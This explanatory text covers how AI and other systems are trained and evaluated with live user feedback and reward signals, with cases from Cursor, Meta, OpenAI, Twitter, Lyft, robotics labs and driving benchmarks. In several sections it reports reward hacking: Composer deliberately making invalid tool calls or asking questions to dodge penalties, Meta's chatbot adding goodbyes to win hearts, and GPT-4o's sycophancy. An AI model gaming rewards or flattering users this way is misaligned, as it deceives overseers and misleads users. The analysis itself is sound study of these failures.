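The training method updates the model using users' reactions to the current version. After each update, those reactions are out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new ones. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting reactions to it took between an hour and a half and two hours.

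Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so programmers would get about as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

The acceptance rate would be a bad reward by itself, because a model that suggested only closing brackets could score almost 100%. Jain's version avoids this, since withholding a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance forgoes an average reward of 0.15. But it measures only whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, so the model still receives 0.75 if the programmer deletes the code an hour later.

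### A new model every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson and colleagues described its training in March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. The company converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

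Live users can't replace simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks give several reasons. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the training can compare the attempts, but a live user provides only one. A bad attempt wastes some computing time in simulation but annoys a customer in the product. And if the model is poor, people stop using it and there is no feedback. Some researchers therefore simulate the users as well. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that reacts to several recommendations from the same starting point. But Cassano says a coding model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and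 then tries tricks it doesn't use in the real product.

Cursor evaluated its live training with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%.

All the figures for Tab and Composer are the company's own. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error for Composer, and some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may reflect the faster responses. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal in the interview. If the signal includes persisting edits and dissatisfied messages, improvement on those measures mostly confirms that the training works.

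Jain compared a new Tab model with its predecessor. Behdin and colleagues use Tab as evidence that deployed systems should never stop learning, but testing that claim would require comparing a model that kept learning with a copy that stopped.

### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Tab earns a reward of 0 when it shows nothing, as its designers intended. Composer learned two unintended ways to get a similar result.

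One problem involved tool calls, the instructions by which the model reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is discarded and carries no penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so Composer learned to make them on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

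The other involved the clarifying questions mentioned earlier. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Sometimes a question is the right response. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor has since changed the reward.

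One of the A/B measures could have made this second hack look like progress. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 54, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 20. Users keep 74% of the edits overall. If Composer replaces all the risky edits with questions, users keep 90%, but they end up with 20 fewer useful edits. The company would see the problem only if it also counted the edits.

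### Whether users catch the cheating

Cursor's two examples of reward hacking give little support to its claim that real users make such hacking harder to get away with. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and they don't say how anyone found the broken tool calls.

Meta ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the claim. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to replies. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tried three weights for the love reward and randomly assigned users to the resulting chatbots, with at least a million prompts for each.

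| Weight on love reward | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as others to have one in the training data, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on love reactions, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

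The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so for every 100,000 replies, the chatbot received about 28 more hearts and said "bye" about 2,000 more times.

Some of the extra hearts may reflect a real improvement. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may well prefer a cheerful tone. But users didn't flag the goodbyes as a bug. Han and colleagues found them by reading the replies, while positive feedback from users was increasing.

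Users may approve of replies that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. One example was a chatbot writing someone's romantic messages word for word. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. The study measured potential rather than actual harm, but some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, possibly after giving the conversation a thumbs up.

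Cursor's claim remains more plausible for programmers, who soon see when code doesn't run.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through testing.

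The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used its memory of a user, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Changes that are harmless individually can easily do this in combination. Suppose a customer of the lamp shop has rewired a lamp herself and asks whether it looks safe. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.6. Adding the thumbs signal gives the flattering reply an extra 0.12, for a total of 0.72, which is still below the honest reply. A second change adds another 0.12, which brings the flattering reply to 0.84 and puts it above the honest one.

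Before the release, the model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery specifically. Some of the expert testers, who talk to a new model and judge how it behaves, said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

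The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B tests were weak evidence because one of their measures, thumbs ratings, was also used as a reward in the new training. The tests also measured usage and users' preferences between pairs of replies. The experts' impressions were the only evidence that the training had not used.

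OpenAI says that after the release it monitored early usage and internal signals, including users' feedback. Users therefore helped to expose the fault within days, which gives some support to Cursor's view. But they did so only after a full release to a product with 500 million weekly users, and the smaller test group had reacted favorably.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Its most useful promise was probably to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good, because the next fault may be one that nobody has written a test for. But testers' impressions will sometimes hold back a good update.

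Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model with only the thumbs signal removed. The claim that this signal was partly to blame is therefore OpenAI's judgement, which the company states cautiously.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds learn mostly from engagement, which covers anything users do with a post, whether or not it expresses an opinion as a thumbs up does. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

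In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see more like it.

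Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would beat a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the algorithm did 0.18 standard deviations worse than showing the latest, so its tweet would win only about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would have called it a clear success.

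The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. This may explain why people engaged with political tweets they said they didn't want.

Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues built a feed for each person from their ten favourites among the roughly 20 tweets they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the person's own side and about as much towards their opponents. Surveys are probably a better proxy than engagement, but an owner who switched to them would still be relying on a proxy.

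The study has limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one by one in a questionnaire, which isn't how people read a feed. The study also compared the feeds at a single moment. If the algorithm had already led people to post angrier tweets, those tweets would also appear in the feed of recent tweets, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

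### Matching drivers and riders

The ride-hailing company Lyft had a clearer reward. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns, while in use, which driver to send to which rider. The reward is the driver's earnings in dollars from a trip, or 0 while the driver is idle.

The system keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of how much an average driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am makes $300 and another makes $150, the estimate is $225. Ignoring cancellations, the value of giving a driver a trip is

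$$r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip, $\gamma$ is the discount and $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination. Suppose a driver downtown can expect to earn $40, one in a quiet suburb $15 and one at the airport $45. Leaving out the discount, an $18 trip to the suburb is worth 18 + 15 − 40, or −$7, while a $12 trip to the airport is worth $17. The cheaper trip is better because of where it leaves the driver.

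Every few seconds, the system considers all the waiting riders and free drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total value. It then adjusts its estimates based on what the drivers earned. In Miami, where drivers were scarce around New Year's Eve, the estimates rose well above the previous week's and came back down a few days later.

This reward is better than a heart or a thumbs up because drivers want the money itself, the fare is known by the end of the trip, and the matching system can't raise it through flattery. But it leaves out riders, who care about waiting times and prices, so Lyft had to measure their experience separately.

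Lyft ran a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new systems. An ordinary A/B test would not have worked, because riders in both groups would share the same drivers. If the new system spread drivers more evenly across the city, riders in the old system's group would find cars more easily too, and the test would miss part of the benefit. In a simplified version of the switchback, the company picks a system at random for one hour and uses the other for the next. A week later it reverses the two, so that each hour of the week runs under both systems. Each region has its own random schedule, and the analysts discard data from just before and after each switch.

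The real periods had to be longer than an hour because most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch to the new system. Drivers only move to better places as trips take them there. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, which gave it fewer than 42 per region each week, and it ran the experiment for a month.

With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Lyft, estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. These are also a company's own figures, but they are stronger evidence than Cursor's because the published reward doesn't include riders' ratings or failed requests.

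Lyft compared the new system with its old way of matching, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from continuing to learn after release. A switchback also can't detect slow effects, because every rider and driver experiences both systems within days. If drivers gradually became dissatisfied with the new system and left, there would be no group that had used only the old system to compare them with.

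### Judging success over months

Companies that run many online experiments have developed several ways to deal with slow effects and conflicting measures. They usually start with an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure chosen before an experiment to decide which version wins. This measure should respond within weeks but reflect what the company wants over years. The lamp shop's owner could use the share of complaints that end with no further email and no returned lamp within 30 days. Emails per customer would be a bad choice, because an assistant that gave confusing answers would raise it.

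A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount, however much the main criterion improves. The tests that Cursor runs before releasing each version of Composer work like guardrails, and a minimum number of edits would too. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. Meta's chatbot was rewarded for helpfulness, but with enough weight on hearts, more hearts could make up for a 16% drop in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when a reply also scores highly on helpfulness, which is closer to a guardrail.

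Guardrails need a lot of data to detect rare harms. Suppose the new assistant gives dangerous wiring advice to 0.4% of customers, up from 0.2%. Among 1,000 customers, that is a change from two cases to four, which could easily be chance. Adding more guardrails doesn't solve this, and it makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would set off at least one about 64% of the time.

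To measure slow effects, a company can keep a long-term holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version for months. The owner could leave a tenth of her customers with January's assistant all year. By December, both groups would have been through the same courier strikes and Christmas rush, so a difference between them would not be due to the season or a change in the customers. The comparison would also show directly whether nightly retraining beats a frozen assistant.

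If the new assistant is better, the holdout customers get worse service. The method also needs many customers. If 30% of customers order again within a year, the owner would need about 8,400 in each of two equal groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 32%. With 500 in each, she could reliably detect only a rise of about eight percentage points or more.

Holdouts also miss effects that reach everyone. Milli and colleagues discuss experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents. Such experiments can't measure how the algorithm influences what people post, because users in both groups see posts by people who are used to the algorithm.

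If a company can't wait, it can use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. Let $T$ be the version a customer gets, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the long-term outcome. A surrogate is safe if

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

This means that once we know $S$, knowing which version the customer had doesn't help us predict $Y$. The version must affect $Y$ only through $S$. The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be the same as in the older data from which the company learned it.

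A correlation between $S$ and $Y$ isn't enough to make $S$ a reliable surrogate for $Y$. Suppose 50 of every 100 customers give a thumbs up, and 40% of them order again within a year, compared with 20% of the others. That makes 30 repeat orders. A new assistant raises the number of thumbs up to 70, so the owner uses the same percentages to predict 34 repeat orders. But the extra 20 customers clicked because the assistant falsely promised delivery by Monday, and only two of them order again. The 50 who would have clicked anyway place 20 repeat orders, and the 30 who don't click place six. The total is 28, two fewer than with the old assistant.

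Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to be a good surrogate for retention, meaning that a user is still active in the second week. The odds of retention were 8% higher for every ten-point rise in the share of first-day replies to which a user gave a heart, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But these figures compare different users, and people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often. If so, getting someone to give more hearts would not necessarily bring that person back. The A/B test measured hearts, and Han and colleagues leave training on retention itself for future work. They say that the goodbyes may raise short-term ratings at the expense of long-term engagement.

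A better check would be to test whether, across many past updates, those that brought more hearts also brought more people back. Even that could fail once hearts became the reward, because past updates would have raised hearts mostly as a side effect of other improvements. A company that trains on a surrogate therefore also has to keep a holdout and measure the long-term outcome directly, even though the results come months later.

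## Robots and laboratories that learn by trial

Cursor and Lyft can collect rewards with almost no extra work because their computers automatically receive each keypress or fare. A robot that folds laundry has no such signal. Its cameras record the shirt it has put down, but someone still has to decide whether the job is done.

Every attempt is also slow. When a robot practices folding laundry, somebody has to crumple the shirt and put it back in the basket after each attempt. For one round of training its robot-control model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the company Physical Intelligence collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Each attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so the round could take nearly 17 hours of robot time, not counting the resets. In Patel's terms, folding laundry is clearly not grindable. Trial and error can also break things. The company's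 coffee-making robot can drop a heavy metal filter or spill the coffee, and it can't learn to avoid either without some risk of doing it.

### Scoring a folded shirt

Amin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot took one item from a basket, folded it and stacked it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. A perfect fold fails if it takes 205 seconds or ends up in the wrong corner. Collar position isn't part of the rule, so a shirt with its collar underneath can pass. The same shirt would fail in another of the team's experiments, which required the collar to face up.

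Partial credit is harder to define. Suppose time runs out when the robot has spread the shirt flat and folded in one sleeve. Counting folds would give it little credit, even though it may have done most of the work by finding the corners of the crumpled shirt. Or suppose it has made every fold, but crookedly. It has to unfold the shirt to fix this, so a reward for looking finished would discourage the repair.

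Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use a five-point scale. The shirts in the table are illustrations of how it might apply.

| Score | State at the end | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the task | Still crumpled in the basket |
| 2 | A small change, far from enough | On the table but unfolded |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Half folded |
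| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Folded, slightly out of place |
| 5 | Every requirement met | Folded and in the right corner |

A fold that hides the collar earns 4 if showing the collar is a minor requirement and 3 if it is a major one, so someone still has to decide which it is. The scale also covers only the final state, so a robot that knocks a lamp off the table while making a perfect fold can still earn 5.

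Lee and colleagues gave partial credit because robots learned considerably faster from it in simulation. They compared reward models trained to judge only success or failure with others trained to judge progress.

### Making failures out of successes

A reward model for robots is usually a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. It scores a video of an attempt against the instruction, and training adjusts it until its scores match known ones. Few of the training videos show failures, because researchers record demonstrations to show robots what to do, and nearly all of these end in success. A model trained only on successful attempts could match every known score by giving every video the top score.

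Lee and colleagues turned videos of successes into examples of failure and partial progress in two ways. They kept a video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is "place the pepper on the shelf" and failure if it is "clean the pot". They also cut videos short, so a recording of a robot folding a shirt might end after the first sleeve. Another AI model then checked whether each new score fitted the scale. They also added real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' work. This gave them about 45,000 training examples, plus 2,831 test examples that people had checked.

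They measured each model by the average distance between its score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2. The best of the 22 models they tested was their own 8-billion-parameter model, which was off by 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was specially trained for robotics, was off by 0.91.

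No model was best at everything. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.40 on one collection of recordings and 1.49 on another. Lee and colleagues' best model was off by 1.39 on a collection of recordings of two robot arms handling towels, so always answering 3 might have been more accurate. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The constructed failures may have helped less than the overall results suggest. When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without them, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on RoboArena, where the failures were genuine, the error was 0.80 without the constructed failures and 0.81 with them. The failures in the rest of the test came from the same relabelling and cutting as those in training, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the results of that process. Lee and colleagues think that RoboArena,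 which uses one type of robot, covers too little to teach a model about other types. Testing on genuine failures from many types of robot would help settle this.

They also used the reward models to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. These are its success rates over 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 5% | 10% |
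| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between 80% and 90% on the drawer task is only two attempts out of 20, but the gap between the two reward models on the monkey task is too large to be luck. Gemini made some basic mistakes. It gave a 5 to a robot that had left the drawer closed, a 2 to one that had opened it, and a 5 to one that was still holding the monkey above the towel. The two models' average errors differed by only about a quarter of a point, but there was a large difference in what the robot learned with each.

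### Comparing one attempt with another

A single score at the end doesn't show the robot which part of its attempt went wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a model to score every frame of a video. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, they set the correct progress at frame $t$ to

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

These labels take no extra work to produce, but they measure elapsed time, which is only a proxy for progress. If a demonstrator spends the first 60 of 100 seconds flattening a crumpled shirt, the flat shirt is labeled 60% done, but if the next demonstration starts with a flat shirt, the same state is labeled 0%. The formula doesn't work for failed attempts, which may never get near the goal or may approach it and then move away from it.

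Liang and colleagues therefore added comparisons. The model watches two attempts and predicts which one carried out the instruction better, so nobody has to say how bad a failure was. Some pairs set a success against a failure at the same task, and others set the right task against a different one. In a third kind, the model sees a recording and a version that partly runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. Training reduces the sum of three errors:

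$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The last term covers the model's frame-by-frame judgement of whether the task is complete. The training data contain more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot, many of which show failed attempts.

For the main test, the researchers collected 976 new recordings and checked whether the models could correctly rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better of two RoboReward models scored 0.50. If there were no ties, those scores would mean 82% and 75% of pairs were in the right order.

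A version of Robometer that learned only from progress labels scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Another common test checks whether predicted progress rises steadily during a successful video. All three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on that test, so it showed almost no benefit from adding comparisons and failed attempts.

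Robometer also worked better as a reward. On a one-stage task, a real robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. They chose the tasks and used the smaller RoboReward model, so the gap could be narrower elsewhere. With Robometer, people only had to reset the scene.

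Cloth was still difficult. In a separate test of failure detection, with 100 attempts at seven tasks, Robometer averaged 0.81 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On folding a towel it scored 0.58, no better than a simple method based on how uncertain the robot's own model was. Liang and colleagues also point out that a camera can't measure contact forces or how firm a grip is, so Robometer may not detect a slipping object until it falls. A sleeve bunched up inside a neat-looking fold would be just as hard to detect.

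### A robot that trains on its own attempts

Physical Intelligence left the judging to people. They watched each attempt, rated several aspects of its quality, and the company combined the ratings into a single label of success or failure. Amin and colleagues turned that label into a reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

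If a step lasted one second, a robot that folded a shirt in 90 seconds would earn −90 in total, and one that took 150 seconds would earn −150. The failure penalty $C$ has to be large. If it were 10 and an attempt ended as soon as the shirt fell on the floor, a robot that threw the shirt down after five seconds would earn −15, a better score than any realistic fold would earn.

A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many time steps remain before success. Its predictions are used to score the robot's movements, much as Lyft values a trip. Suppose the network predicts that 80 seconds remain and, ten seconds later, that 60 remain. The robot has made 20 seconds of progress in ten, so its movements were ten seconds better than expected. The training data include good and bad movements, each labelled by whether its score beat a set threshold. In use, the robot always receives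 the "better" label as part of its instructions, so it can learn from its failures without copying them.

The amount of human help varied by task. The robots practised on T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections. For cardboard box assembly, each of two rounds had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator took over by remote control to correct it. The training treats every correction as a good movement, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't correct consistently and can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. People also had to reset the scene and label the results throughout.

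The fairest comparison is with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before any practice. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a difficult laundry task with button-up shirts, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50%. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and had doubled after the second, so a company that stopped after one round would have concluded that the method failed. In the experiment with the strict rule about collars, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break.

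Both the reward and the success rate came from people's labels. The same kind of overlap made some of Cursor's results hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem here because the raters judge the shirt itself, not a customer's reaction to it. However, they can only label what they can see at the time. If the robot packed lamps, they could approve a box of lamps that later arrived cracked.

The system also learns in batches rather than continuously. The company collects a set of attempts, retrains the model and repeats the process. Retraining always starts from the original pre-trained model, because this helped to stop the robot's behaviour from drifting over several rounds.

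### What counts as making a new material

Automated laboratories may still need human judgement, even though instruments measure their results. The A-Lab in Berkeley uses robots to mix powders, heat them and analyse the products. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Models trained on published chemistry proposed the first recipes. The lab then X-rayed each product and compared the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target compound.

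When the target made up half of the powder or less, an algorithm used the results so far to choose another recipe. This improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing at first. In one case, the algorithm avoided an intermediate compound that left too little energy to drive the last step of the reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%. The lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days.

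The lab's original count, which *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats, was 41 new compounds from 58 targets. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), critics led by Leeman questioned the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns and said the lab had neglected disorder. The calculated structures give every atom a fixed place, but in a real powder two similar metals may share their places at random. Szymanski and colleagues counted a partly disordered version of the target as a success. That is reasonable for testing whether a recipe works, but the disordered version could be a substance chemists already knew.

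In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They analysed the X-ray patterns for the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36. For the remaining four, the patterns alone could not distinguish the target from other known substances. These changes lower the success rate from 71% to 63%. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

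Even the count of 36 confirmed compounds depends on how success is defined. Many of the samples contain large amounts of by-products, so a chemist who needed pure powders would count fewer. The measured yield was good enough to guide the choice of the next recipe, but it couldn't show that a compound was new, because yield doesn't indicate whether other chemists have already made it.

Progress is harder to dispute when a lab optimises a property that people want for its own sake, such as the efficiency of a solar cell. *Accelerated Emergence* describes SPINBOT, a system from Brabec's group for making solar cells from perovskites, a family of crystals. It explored ten settings of the manufacturing process and produced cells that turned more than 23% of the light's energy into electricity. But high efficiency in a fresh cell doesn't guarantee that the cell will last for years or be cheap to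 make, and a company that sells solar panels needs all three.

### Agreeing with a recorded driver

Mistakes on a real road can kill people, so developers of self-driving systems do much of their testing on recordings. In an open-loop test, the system receives data recorded by a human-driven car and predicts where the car should go next. The test compares this prediction with what the human did, but the prediction doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next.

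The results can differ because small errors build up only in closed-loop tests. A car that steers one degree off course will be 0.7 metres out of place after 40 metres, which might be the length of one open-loop prediction. The next prediction starts from the human's position again, so the error doesn't carry over. In a closed-loop test, a system that didn't correct itself would be 3.5 metres out after 200 metres, roughly the width of a lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests therefore can't measure whether a system recovers from its mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that they often penalise reasonable alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human overtook.

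Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for systems tested in both open loop and closed loop. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure on recordings | Systems | Rank correlation with score in simulated driving |
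|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined safety and progress score | 8 | 0.90 |

A useful distance measure would have a correlation close to −1, because a smaller distance should mean better driving. With seven systems, −0.36 could easily be chance, and the figures Wang and colleagues print for those systems give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14. The system that stayed closest to the human's path had the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a popular set of recordings using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

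The combined score does much better. It is

$$N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

where $N$ stands for avoiding collisions, $D$ for staying on the drivable surface, $T$ for keeping a safe time gap, $C$ for comfort and $P$ for progress. If the predicted path causes a crash, $N$ is zero and so is the whole score, however comfortable the ride. Avoiding collisions therefore works as a guardrail.

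Eight systems is a small sample, and it includes only those whose developers chose to publish both results. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models on three levels of open-loop questions and found weaker correlations with simulated driving. The correlation was 0.66 for identifying what is in the scene, 0.60 for combining that information and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning about it. Open-loop tests may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues mention a finding by Waymo that lower open-loop error consistently went with fewer closed-loop failures within a single family of models, but that this relationship did not hold between families.

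The driving score depends on somebody's definition of good driving. SafeDrive came third of the eight systems on the combined open-loop score but only fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because the simulator can penalise a car for driving too slowly. However, these eight results come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately, so caution may not be the whole explanation. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 66 in a version that penalises slow driving, and 74 in one that doesn't and has a looser time limit.

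## Why tens of thousands of test examples still leave gaps

A test suite with tens of thousands of emails can still miss what matters to the owner of the lamp shop. Suppose she now has 20,000 emails, and the assistant handles 80% of them as she would. Its success rate with real customers may differ from 80% because of sampling error or gaps in coverage. Adding more emails of the same sort reduces sampling error but doesn't improve coverage.

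### Sampling error and missing coverage

Sampling error comes from luck in which emails happened to enter the suite. If the emails are independent of one another, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0028$$

or 0.28 percentage points. The true rate for emails like these would almost certainly lie between 79% and 81%.

Test emails are seldom independent, though. The owner's might come in 200 groups of 100, with each group about a single incident, such as a courier strike or a faulty batch of lamps. An assistant that gets one email about the strike right will probably get most of the others right too. If the correlation between results within a group is 0.2, the suite is only as informative as a much smaller number of independent emails:

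$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.2} \approx 960$$

The standard error is then about 1.3 points. Another hundred emails would reduce it a little if they were about new incidents, but hardly at all if they were about the strike.

Now suppose the suite contains only customers' first emails, because those were easy to export. In real use, 30% of emails continue a dispute that began days earlier, and the assistant handles only 40% of those well. Its true success rate is

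$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 68\%$$

This is 12 points below the test score, or about nine times the larger of the two standard errors. If the owner added two million more independent first emails, the standard error would fall to about 0.03 points, but the score would still be 80% because the test would still measure the wrong quantity.

She would learn more from a hundred emails drawn at random from last month's inbox. About 30 of them would involve disputes, and the assistant would handle about 68 of the hundred well. The standard error on a sample that small is nearly 5 points, but a score of 68% would still give her good reason to doubt the 80%. She could then test a hundred dispute emails, look up how common disputes are and combine the two rates as above, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

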